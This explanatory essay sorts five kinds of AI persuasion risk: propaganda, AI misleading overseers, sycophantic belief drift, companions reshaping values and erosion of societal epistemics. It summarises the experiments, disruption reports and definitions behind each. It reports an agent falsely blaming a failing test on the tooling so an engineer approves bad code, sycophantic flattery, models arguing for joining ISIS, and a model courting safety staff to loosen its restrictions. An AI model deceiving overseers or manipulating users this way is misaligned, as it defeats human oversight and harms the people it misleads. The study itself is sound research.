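# Five threats that go by the name of AI persuasion risk

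## What people mean by AI persuasion risk

AI persuasion risk refers to the harm that may follow when artificial intelligence systems change what people believe or do. Most of the discussion concerns chatbots, which run on large language models, programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text to produce more of it. Beth Barnes wrote an early essay on the subject in 2021, and in 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, included persuasion among the dangers it tracked under its safety rules. Researchers, companies and governments now use the name for at least five threats. These have different causes and victims, and good evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

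The sentence "a chatbot changed someone's mind" could describe any of five threats. A voter might change her mind after ten minutes of arguing with a bot that a foreign government set up to win over people like her. An engineer might accept software he had meant to reject because the AI agent that wrote it falsely told him that the failing test was due to a known fault in the testing tool. A hobbyist might become certain of his private theory of physics after three months of conversation with a chatbot that praised every version of it. Someone who has spent a year with an endlessly patient AI companion, a chatbot that serves as a friend, partner or confidant, might no longer think that friendship should involve putting up with anybody. The sentence could also describe each of the many millions of people who take their questions to the same few chatbots and have stopped checking the answers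 elsewhere. None of them has changed their mind about anything large, but the newspapers and reference works that used to catch errors are losing the readers who paid for them.

The voter is the target of disinformation. The engineer is an overseer, someone who trains, evaluates or monitors an AI system or approves its actions, and the system has misled him. The amateur physicist has undergone belief drift, a gradual movement of his beliefs towards an end that nobody chose. It came from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user rather than be accurate. The companion has changed what its user values. The loss of checking damages societal epistemics, the institutions and habits a society uses to find things out and to check and correct its beliefs. Each case needs its own threat model, an account of who or what causes the harm, to whom, and by which steps.

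### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Much of the recent research takes its vocabulary from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). The paper divides influence, its broadest term, into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Coercion works through incentives that a person cannot resist, such as a threat of violence. Exploitation takes unjust advantage of a person's circumstances. Persuasion shapes a person's beliefs or actions in a way that they could, at least in theory, resist. It can be fair (rational persuasion) or unfair (manipulation).

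*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) keeps this scheme and puts more weight on the target's reasoning. In rational persuasion, the persuader is open about their goals and offers relevant facts and sound reasons, so the attempt succeeds only if the evidence survives the target's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the target's ability to reason by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation in which the persuader deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion falls outside persuasion because it removes options by force, and the paper also leaves out nudging, which changes how options are presented.

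Suppose you want a friend to see a doctor about a cough. Showing him the figures on early treatment is rational persuasion. Telling him that his children will never forgive him if he dies is manipulation, even if it is true. Inventing a cousin who died of the same cough is deception, and threatening to have him evicted is coercion.

Here, persuasion means influence that changes what someone believes or does by working on their thinking, whether fairly or not. Some philosophers reserve the word for fair influence. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of the field, uses it for both kinds, partly because people and models instructed to change somebody's opinion tend to mix fair and unfair methods. A result about persuasion therefore doesn't, by itself, establish manipulation.

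Persuasion and manipulation are hard to tell apart in a real conversation, as El-Sayed and colleagues admit. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about his body. Jones and Bergen add the selective use of facts, where every statement is true and the influence comes from which ones are chosen. Some evaluators don't make the distinction. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) treats "persuasion and manipulation" as a single category and counts any significant shift of opinion as a success. Under that definition, a model that changes people's minds with honest arguments scores as badly as one that does so by lying. The report gives success rates of 82.6 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 98.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

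Persuasion can do harm through its method or its result. Akbulut and colleagues call harm from the method "process harm" and hold that manipulation always involves it, because manipulation disrespects a person's ability to think for themselves even when it fails. "Outcome harm" is a change of belief or behaviour that damages the person's interests. Fair persuasion can cause outcome harm too. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, good arguments persuade someone to give a child a nutritious meal, but that person cannot know that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

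The two kinds of harm need two measurements. Propensity is how often a model attempts a given kind of influence, and efficacy is how often the attempts succeed. Akbulut and colleagues estimate propensity by counting replies that contain cues such as appeals to guilt, false promises or invented urgency. They found that neither measure reliably predicts the other. They call the second measure "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy because some people may have changed their minds in response to a good argument.

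### Whether a machine can intend anything

Ordinary ideas of manipulation and deception rely on intent. Someone who gives you the wrong train time in good faith has misled you without deceiving you. It is much harder to tell whether a chatbot has deceived you or only misled you, because there is no agreement about what its intention would consist of.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023) sorts the existing notions of manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The most important distinction is between incentive and intent. A system has an incentive to change people if changing them raises its score in training. Intent also requires something like a process of reasoning or planning in which the change plays a part, and researchers have no settled way to measure that.

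Recommender systems, the programs that choose what a user sees next on a video or social media site, show how different the two can be. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) describes the worry that people with extreme tastes are easier to predict, which could lead such a system to make its users more extreme. A group at Berkeley found in simulation that some recommenders shifted users' preferences away from their natural course. When Burtell and Woodside wrote, it was unclear whether this happens on real sites. The argument doesn't require the software to have a plan.

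Carroll and colleagues see a problem whether or not manipulation is defined as requiring intent. If intent is required, a system that has learned by trial and error to play on people's fears doesn't count as manipulative, provided that nobody can find a plan inside it. If intent isn't required, purely accidental influence may count as manipulation. Under their own definition, which is based on conduct, a system manipulates if it acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly.

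Other definitions don't require intent. Burtell and Woodside define AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs. Blake Lemoine is a good example of why intent need not be part of the definition. Lemoine, a Google engineer, came to believe in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, though Google had no wish to convince him of this. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, a Cardiff University philosophy blog post, treats manipulation the same way. It argues that the algorithm itself is the manipulator, so what particular engineers intended matters less than whether the company took enough care before releasing it.

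A widely cited definition by Park and colleagues treats AI deception as the systematic production of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, regardless of what the system believes or wants. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) accepts this definition for classifying risks but argues that it is too coarse to explain why a model did what it did. The definition covers a game-playing program that bluffs, a chatbot that flatters and a person who uses a chatbot to generate fraudulent text. Anyone who wants to prevent these has to treat them separately, because retraining the chatbot to flatter less doesn't stop someone from using it for fraud.

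Ward and colleagues try to keep intent and make it testable. Under their definition, as restated in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), an agent intentionally causes an outcome if that outcome is the reason it chose its policy over an alternative. The test is whether the alternative would suit the agent just as well if the outcome were guaranteed whatever it did.

One case for this test is a chatbot that calls a user's weak business plan brilliant and gets a high rating for it. If the high rating were guaranteed, flattery would have no advantage over honesty, so the chatbot intended the rating. If instead the user were certain to believe in the plan whatever the chatbot said, the chatbot would still flatter him, because an honest reply would annoy him and lower the rating. The false belief was therefore a by-product. The chatbot misled the user without intending to, and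 if deception requires intent, it did not deceive him. The test is neat, but applying it requires knowing what the chatbot prefers, and a trained model has no explicit list of preferences to consult.

Beliefs raise a similar difficulty. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), deception requires that an agent mislead another while holding accurate beliefs itself, and researchers should be careful about using the word when they have not shown both. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why showing both is hard. A language model's apparent beliefs change easily with the text it is given, and models tend to treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A model that lies in a test may therefore be playing a liar because the test seems to call for one.

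Jones and Bergen settle for an observable criterion and call deception strategic when it depends on rewards or instructions. The system gives a false answer when falsehood is rewarded, but can give the true one when rewards or instructions favor it. Hallucinations, which are fluent falsehoods without this pattern, do not qualify. The experimenter changes the incentive and checks whether the falsehood goes away. This test separates error from something more worrying without requiring a view about machine minds, though it leaves open what, if anything, the system wants.

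The importance of machine intent depends on the threat. When a government runs a propaganda bot, the intent is the government's, and the bot needs none of its own. In belief drift, by definition, no one is trying to lead the user to a particular belief. Machine intent matters most when a system misleads its overseers, because they may approve an honest mistake as readily as a deliberate lie, but only a system that lies deliberately can be expected to adapt when they improve their checks.

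### Training on human feedback

Several of the threats stem from how developers finish training their chatbots. After a model has learned to produce text, they adjust it to produce answers people rate highly, most often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict which answer people will prefer. This spares the developer from asking a human about every answer (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

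*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual mathematical form for the comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). This is 50 per cent when the rewards are equal, about 73 per cent when A's reward is higher by one, and about 88 per cent when it is higher by two. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make people's actual choices most probable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes some newer methods that skip the reward model and adjust the chatbot directly from the comparisons.

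That formula does not refer to truth. Truth affects the score if raters can spot a false answer and mark it down. If they can't, an answer that seems right scores as well as one that is right, and an answer that pleases may score higher. This gives a model an incentive, in Carroll and colleagues' sense, to win people's approval by whatever means work on them. Ratings from ordinary users can have the same effect. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks among the signals used in training, and says that an update made ChatGPT flatter its users because the company focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, none of which the company had intended. It is less clear exactly where the fault arises. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points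 out that most of the earlier evidence is observational and often does not separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the algorithm that optimises for it.

### What a percentage point measures

Persuasion experiments usually report their effects in percentage points, but the unit can mean quite different things. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), adults in the UK rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. Some talked to a model that argued for a position, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards. For one version of GPT-4o it was 11.76 points, so if the control group had averaged 50, the group that talked to the model would have averaged about 62.

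An average shift of 12 points could mean that everybody moved 12 points, or that one person in five moved 60 and the rest didn't move, so we can't conclude that 12 people in a hundred changed sides. People also confuse percentages with percentage points. In the same study, a conversation with GPT-4o beat a written message from it by 2.94 points, which can also be described as "41% more persuasive" and then sounds much more alarming.

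When the outcome is an action, researchers measure persuasion by how many more people take it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

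Conversations that changed opinions more did not reliably produce more signatures. The correlation between the effects on attitudes and on signatures was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither was distinguishable from zero. Packing the conversation with information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of the eight for getting signatures. The attitude effects came mainly from people who had not supported the cause, while the signatures came mainly from people who already did.

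Two figures in percentage points may measure entirely different things. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists in one table a 40-point rise in people's error rate in an experiment on sabotage and a 16.5-point fall in belief in conspiracy theories. It warns that the studies measure effects in different ways, so a reader learns very little from ranking the rows by size.

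### Five questions that separate the threats

A report that an AI system has influenced someone becomes more useful once five things are known about it.

- Who, if anyone, wants the change? An operator who has picked the belief in advance can be caught, sanctioned or cut off from the model. Where nobody picked it, there is no one to catch, and the remedy has to lie in how developers build the system or how people use it.
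- Who is the target? An overseer may have logs, time and a professional duty to be suspicious. A voter reading a message on a phone has none of these, so success with voters is weak evidence about overseers. The reverse holds as well.
- What changes: a belief, an approval, a value or an institution? A tired reviewer can approve something without believing that it is safe, much as a person can sign a petition without any change of opinion.
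- How fast does it happen? The petition conversations lasted seven minutes on average. That is long enough to test a political argument and far too short to detect a change that takes a year.
- What observation would show that it is happening? If nobody can name one, the threat may still be real, but a study cannot yet count for or against it.

The table gives the answers for each threat. The speeds are rough, and the last column describes what good evidence would look like, whether or not anyone has it.

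| Threat | Who, if anyone, wants the change? | Who is the target? | What changes? | How fast? | What would show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People using AI for disinformation and propaganda | A person or organisation that has chosen the belief or action in advance | Voters, customers or another public | A belief, or an act such as a vote | Minutes for one reader, weeks or months for a campaign | Investigators trace the material to an operator, and people who met it differ in belief or behaviour from similar people who did not |
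| AI systems misleading their overseers | Possibly the system itself; possibly nobody, if training has merely rewarded approval | The people who train, evaluate, monitor or approve the system | An approval | Seconds to days, often a single decision | The system's account differs from the record of what it did, and the overseer would withdraw the approval on seeing that record |
| Agreeable chatbots and belief drift | Nobody wants the particular belief, though the developer wants satisfied users | An ordinary user | A belief, and the user's confidence in it | Weeks or months of conversations | Users of an agreeable chatbot move further in the direction they already leaned than similar users of one that disagrees more readily |
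| AI companions shaping what users value | Often nobody, though the developer may want the user to keep coming back | A user with an attachment to the companion | A value, such as what the user wants from other people | Months or years | Over a long period, the priorities of companion users change in ways that those of similar people without companions do not |
| Slow damage to societal epistemics | Usually nobody | A whole society | An institution or a shared habit | Years or decades | Independent checking and correction decline across many people and institutions, even where single answers are accurate |

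The division into five threats is provisional, and there are other reasonable ways to group them. Jones and Bergen use a split that is common in AI safety, between misuse, where people set out to do harm with an AI system, and misalignment, where harm occurs without the user intending it. Propaganda is plainly misuse. But misalignment would have to include both a system that lies to its overseers and a chatbot that is too polite about a business plan. And a society could lose the habit of checking claims without anyone intending harm or any model being faulty.

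El-Sayed and colleagues sort AI persuasion risks by the kind of harm: economic, psychological, political and other. This helps with counting victims but is less useful for deciding which experiment to run, because a propagandist and an AI companion can both cause psychological harm in completely different ways.

Another way to sort the threats is by what does the persuading. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) separates opinion change that comes from a model's bias and arguments from change that comes from its agreeableness. The same mechanism can appear in more than one of the threats in the table. For example, a model could sound as if it agrees with you while moving you toward a different view. A propagandist might want this, and an AI companion might do it by accident.

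*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, uses a taxonomy that divides these threats differently again. It groups large-scale disinformation with surveillance and censorship, and puts fraud and targeted manipulation in a separate category. Emotional dependence on AI falls under overreliance, and handing key decisions to AI systems falls under loss of human agency. Bengio and colleagues instead cover most of these threats under one heading, "Influence and manipulation". The section is in their chapter on malicious use, but it also covers the unintended effects of AI companions, the erosion of public trust and AI systems that evade oversight.

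The same term can refer to different threats. "Influence operation" normally means an organised, usually covert campaign by people to change public opinion or behaviour. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) uses the term for a model that builds trust with executives or safety staff and tries to get them to loosen its restrictions. A company's systems could pass every test for one kind of influence operation without the company learning anything about the other.

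## People using AI to spread disinformation and propaganda

Disinformation is false or misleading material that somebody spreads on purpose. Propaganda is a broader term for material that promotes a cause, and much of it is true. The threat here is that a human actor, such as a government, a political party, a company or an individual, decides what the public should believe or do and uses an AI model to bring that about.

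AI could cut three of the operator's costs. The first is producing content, such as posts, articles and video. The second is persuading people in conversation, which used to require a volunteer to talk to each voter. The third is faking independent agreement by running hundreds of accounts that pose as unconnected people.

Evidence that AI helps propagandists with one task, such as making content, persuading people in conversation or running fake accounts, is weak evidence that it helps with the others. An easily made video has no effect if nobody watches it, and a chatbot that argues well can't persuade people who don't reply to it. Fake accounts can work without persuasive posts, because their purpose is often just to make an opinion look common. Most of the large experiments are about conversation, while the operations that AI companies have exposed mostly produced posts and ran accounts.

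### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the source of the 11.76-point figure for GPT-4o, Hackenburg and colleagues studied what makes a chatbot persuasive. They ran three experiments in the UK with 76,977 participants in total, 19 models and 707 political issues. They varied the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the person. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured every effect against a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

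Bigger models were somewhat more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of 1.59 points. But two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers believed to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, more than the 3.19 points predicted for a hundredfold increase in computing power. The two versions had different post-training, the stage that includes training on human feedback.

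The researchers' own post-training also raised persuasiveness, by as much as 51 per cent. Their most successful method used a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and the reward model picked one. This lifted a small version of Llama, a model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older of the two GPT-4o versions. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points on average. The Llama result matters more for this threat, because no company can cut off an operator who runs a model on his own computer.

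Models were also more persuasive when researchers told them to concentrate on facts and evidence. These models moved people by 10.60 points, 27 per cent more than the 8.34 points for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Some more elaborate techniques did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive, including moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's values.

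Personalisation added only 0.43 points. The researchers gave models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some conditions added details such as age, gender and party, but no version gained more than a point. The UK study therefore offers little support for the common worry about propaganda that an AI has fitted to each reader's weaknesses. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two American studies in which neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the UK study, however, conversations were clearly more persuasive than written messages.

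### Persuasion and accuracy

The models in the UK study persuaded people mainly by making many claims. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. It also became less accurate. A fact-checking model, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 62 per cent of its claims accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Across the study, 81 per cent of claims were rated accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

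To test whether false claims were what persuaded people, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up. It made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors models make without that instruction seem to be a by-product of producing so many claims so fast.

That isn't very reassuring, because the audience didn't appear to notice the errors. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. An operator who doesn't care about the truth therefore faces almost no penalty for making false claims. David Rand, a senior author of the 2025 UK study, adds in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that an argument made only of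 accurate claims can still mislead through what it omits.

### Comparison with human persuaders

Propagandists could already hire people, so it matters whether chatbots are more persuasive than those people. The 2026 experiments compared models with ordinary participants, winners of an online persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters (including four world champions) and professional canvassers. Although the debaters chose the issues and had paid time to research them, the models beat them by 4.6 points. The models beat the canvassers by 5.9 points. Coaching the debaters with help from the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

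Speed seems to explain most of the difference. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while a model produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made the model write short replies at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. For an operator, the advantage of using a model is partly financial. The researchers paid the canvassers £140 an hour, and a canvasser can't hold a thousand conversations at the same time.

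The effects fade. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and that the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate test, a model persuaded people to donate more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than canvassers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

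### Real candidates

Most of these experiments concern policies, and voters' choice of candidate may be harder to change. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants were randomly assigned to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The US experiment had more than 2,000 participants, and AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports a shift of 3.9 points, about four times the effect of a typical political advertisement. The effects were strongest among voters who opposed the model's candidate, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

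These participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, and it is unclear whether the results would hold in a real campaign. Knowing this may have made them resist more, but they had also agreed to sit and listen, which few voters do for a campaign.

### Whether a model agrees to help

Anyone who uses a commercial chatbot to spread propaganda or disinformation needs it to comply. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots do in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, a study for the research group FAR.AI. They instructed one model to persuade, had a second play the user, and had a third judge whether each message attempted to persuade. The 600 topics ranged from the claim that cake is better than pie to the claim that you should kidnap people for ransom.

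Many leading models tried to persuade a simulated user of conspiracy theories and plainly harmful ideas. Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for joining ISIS when asked. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, still tried to persuade the user in around 30 per cent of cases on the worst topics. GPT-4o refused 10 to 40 per cent of the harmful topics, depending on the type, but almost never refused after researchers trained it further on harmful examples.

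The test measures how willing models are to try to persuade people, but it can't show how well they do it because no real people took part in the conversations. The models tested are also old now. After the researchers reported their findings to Google, a later version of Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less likely to argue for extreme positions.

Refusals are also a poor defence against ordinary propaganda. Someone can ask for fifty posts in favour of closer relations with Russia without mentioning crime or violence, and an honest campaigner could make the same request. The deception lies in who posts them and under what name, and the model may never be given that information.

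### What influence operations do with AI

Some of the best evidence of how people use AI for propaganda comes from AI companies' reports on the operations they catch using their models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an unusually elaborate case. A group of ChatGPT users, very likely in Russia, promoted the "International Burke Institute", which called itself an expert community based in Israel. Its website claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the supposed experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One article, on migration, appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science.

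ChatGPT played a modest part in the operation. The operators used it mainly to write posts and comments promoting the site and to make logos for a dozen Telegram channels. Much of the institute's appearance of authority came from copying, which doesn't require AI. Typical posts got few views, though the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

OpenAI rates such cases on the Breakout Scale, which grades an influence operation by how far its material spreads. It placed the Burke operation at the lower end of Category Three, meaning the operation used several platforms and showed some signs of reaching real audiences. It placed a smaller operation, which OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* calls "Tech and Tariffs", in Category One, with activity on a single platform and no evidence of wider spread.

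Other operators use AI to run false identities. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network, probably from China, that campaigned against new American data centres. It used invented personas, as well as code for running accounts on several platforms. MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026) describes an earlier Chinese operation that used thousands of fake accounts to report dissidents' accounts. That operation could silence dissidents without changing anyone's mind, so a study of opinion would miss the harm.

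OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) found that an account's popularity affected how much engagement its posts received more than the use of AI content did. In the cases OpenAI has seen, poor writing doesn't seem to have been what held propagandists back. AI lets them publish far more than before, but that doesn't necessarily bring them followers.

These reports cover only what each company can see on its own service. They miss operators who run downloaded models, and may miss careful ones who use the service. The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes its cases as the most notable and novel ones, not as typical misuse. We therefore can't tell from the reports how common these operations are. View counts don't measure belief, and nobody has compared people who saw the Burke posts with similar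 people who didn't.

### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

A mass audience saw AI content during the US midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns and their supporters spent at least $187 million on advertisements made with AI, according to estimates from the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. The project had found less than $50,000 of such spending in the whole 2024 campaign. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90 per cent of the 2026 spending supported Republicans.

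Campaigns & Elections' *Political Ad Spending Expected to Hit Nearly $11 Billion in 2026* (2025) projects $10.8 billion in political advertising for the cycle, of which AI ads would make up only about 1.7 per cent. Much of their appeal is that they are cheaper to make. IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) quotes one maker of campaign ads as saying that a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate. Of the 220 AI ads the Wesleyan project had found by 11 October, only 27 per cent carried a disclaimer.

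Some of the ads resembled political cartoons, such as one in Michigan that showed the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed and his allies plotting in Greek armour inside a Trojan horse. Others attributed invented words to a real person. A Texas ad showed the Democrat James Talarico delivering a monologue about God and gender that he never gave. Using AI doesn't make an ad disinformation. The Talarico ad is a much better example of the threat than an ad that uses a generated handshake in place of stock footage, which deceives nobody about anything important.

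We don't know whether any of this changed votes. NHPR reported in its headline that the ads "didn't sway voters", but its evidence is the judgement of political strategists and the recollections of a few voters. One of them, a programmer in Texas, remembered thinking that the ads were clearly fake but nothing else about them. Many of the Republicans the ads were meant to help lost, but that proves little because candidates lose for many reasons. Ken Paxton, whose supporters used AI to show his rival John Cornyn dancing with a Democratic congresswoman, won the Texas primary and then lost the general election to Talarico. We can't tell from either result whether the fake dancing affected votes.

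UA.News' *US campaigns spent over $137 million on AI ads* (2026) reports that Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, thinks voters can recognise an AI video and still absorb its false claim. He also expects cheaper production to help candidates with little money. A proper test of an AI ad's effect would randomly show it to some voters and compare their opinions with those of voters who hadn't seen it. But because this would only test AI as a way to make videos, we would learn very little from it about chatbots that argue back.

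### Why a laboratory effect is not a population effect

Everyone in the treatment group of a persuasion experiment hears the argument because researchers pay them to take part, but most people in a country will never hear it. To estimate the effect on a population, we have to multiply the effect on one participant by the share of people reached and by the share of the effect that lasts.

Suppose that a government builds a chatbot that shifts opinion by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and aims it at a country with a million adults. It gets 1 per cent of them, 10,000 people, into a real conversation. By election day 40 per cent of the effect remains. The average shift across the population is then

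10 × 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.04 points.

The views of people who talked to the bot are still 4 points from where they would have been. Everyone else's views are unchanged, so the national average has barely moved. If the conversations took place most of a year before the election and 14 per cent of the initial effect remained, as it did for the models in the 2026 follow-up, the national average would shift by 0.014 points.

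The 1 per cent figure is invented, but real campaigns have had similar response rates. Urban Milwaukee's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that a group supporting the liberal candidate in Wisconsin's April 2026 Supreme Court election sent texts from an AI assistant to more than 1.1 million voters, and just over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9 per cent. KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) reports that another firm sent 2.5 million texts and had between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations. The Wisconsin bot introduced itself as a virtual assistant, so this was open campaigning, but a covert campaign using a bot would also depend on people replying.

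Replying to a text also takes much less engagement than the conversations in the experiments, which lasted a median of 14 minutes in the 2026 study of expert persuaders. KERA News reports that 5 to 10 per cent of people reply to such texts, a higher share than in Wisconsin, but that only 10 to 20 per cent of those who reply go on to exchange ten or more texts. In petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, all eight persuasion strategies got people to sign, and the differences between them were small, which they took to suggest that the hard part is getting people to engage at all.

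The multiplication is crude. It could overestimate the shift because it assumes that people who answer a political text respond like paid survey participants, when they may be unusually interested in politics and harder to move. It also leaves out the other side's bots, which could cancel some of the shift. But it could underestimate the shift because it counts one conversation per person, when an operator could come back every week, and leaves out the friends and relatives who hear the argument second-hand.

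### The sceptics and the replies to them

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made the best-known sceptical case in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), arguing that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. In their view, there was already far more misinformation than anyone could read, and demand for it was limited, so a larger supply would not do much. Better fakes would add little because crude ones already served the people who wanted them. They also doubted that personalised messages would make much difference, since the evidence that such messages worked was thin and they would still have to reach people. Simon and Altay reviewed the evidence on AI and elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) and remained sceptical.

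Parts of the sceptics' case have held up well. Personalisation has added very little, and OpenAI's finding that popular accounts mattered more than AI content is roughly what they would have predicted. But there is now evidence that a chatbot can out-argue a champion debater, and there was little in 2023. Someone who still doubts that AI propaganda will have a large effect has to argue mostly that it won't reach many people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues take that argument seriously. They note that pieces of content differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, and that AI doesn't obviously remove the old obstacles of limited attention and settled opinions.

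One reply is that some elections are very close. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. An average shift of 0.04 points could mean that one person in 2,500 went from complete opposition to complete support. In an electorate of six million, that would be 2,400 people, over four times Bush's margin. The real number of changed votes could be lower or higher, because the same average could come from many people softening a little but voting as they had planned, or from many people near the middle moving just far enough to change sides. A tiny average effect can therefore matter, but the Florida example doesn't show how often it will, and nobody can know beforehand which elections will be that close.

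A second reply is that campaigns don't text people at random. Campaigns & Elections' *Video Ad Spending to Set Record for a Midterm Cycle in 2026* cites an estimate that only about 22 million of America's 117 million likely voters were persuadable. If a campaign could reach 1 per cent of likely voters, all of them persuadable, it would reach more than 5 per cent of the persuadable group. With the same 10-point effect and 40 per cent persistence, the average shift in that group would be about 0.2 points. The average over the whole electorate would still be 0.04 points, but the shift would be entirely among persuadable voters. Choosing whom to contact is different from tailoring the message to each person, so the weak results for personalisation aren't evidence against it.

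The third reply is that persuasion could reach far more than 1 per cent of a population. An operator who texts strangers has to win their attention, but people already choose to use chatbots. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems. People ask these systems about politics, and on some platforms they bring them into public arguments. If persuasion reached 30 per cent of a population this way, with the other numbers unchanged, the average shift would be 1.2 points, which would decide many elections.

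This counts as propaganda only if someone chose the direction. An outside operator can't simply order another company's chatbot to campaign for him, but the company that makes it could. The 2026 study of expert persuaders warns that developers may gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. The 10-point effect also comes from people who spent several minutes arguing about politics with a model that was trying to win. Someone who usually asks a chatbot for recipes and once asks who is running for the Senate hasn't had that kind of conversation, so 1.2 points is much closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

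## AI systems misleading the people who oversee them

In this threat, the AI model itself misleads the people who oversee it. Its targets are the few people who rate its answers in training, test it before release or approve its actions afterwards. Unlike a propagandist, it does not have to find an audience, because its overseers' job is to read what it produces. If it succeeds, they approve something they should have rejected or miss an error.

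One wrong approval can do a lot of damage. When an engineer accepts faulty software, it reaches everyone who uses the product. The harm is harder to see when a rater accepts a wrong answer during training, because the reward model learns from that choice and makes similar answers more likely in future.

### Rewarded error and goal-directed deception

The AI agent that blamed a failing test on the testing tool, leading the engineer to accept bad software, may have had no plan at all. If raters had tended to accept such excuses during training, the agent would have become more likely to produce them, true or false, which is called rewarded error. Or the agent may have been engaged in goal-directed deception, meaning that it was pursuing a goal, such as getting its code into use, and lied because an honest report would have got in the way.

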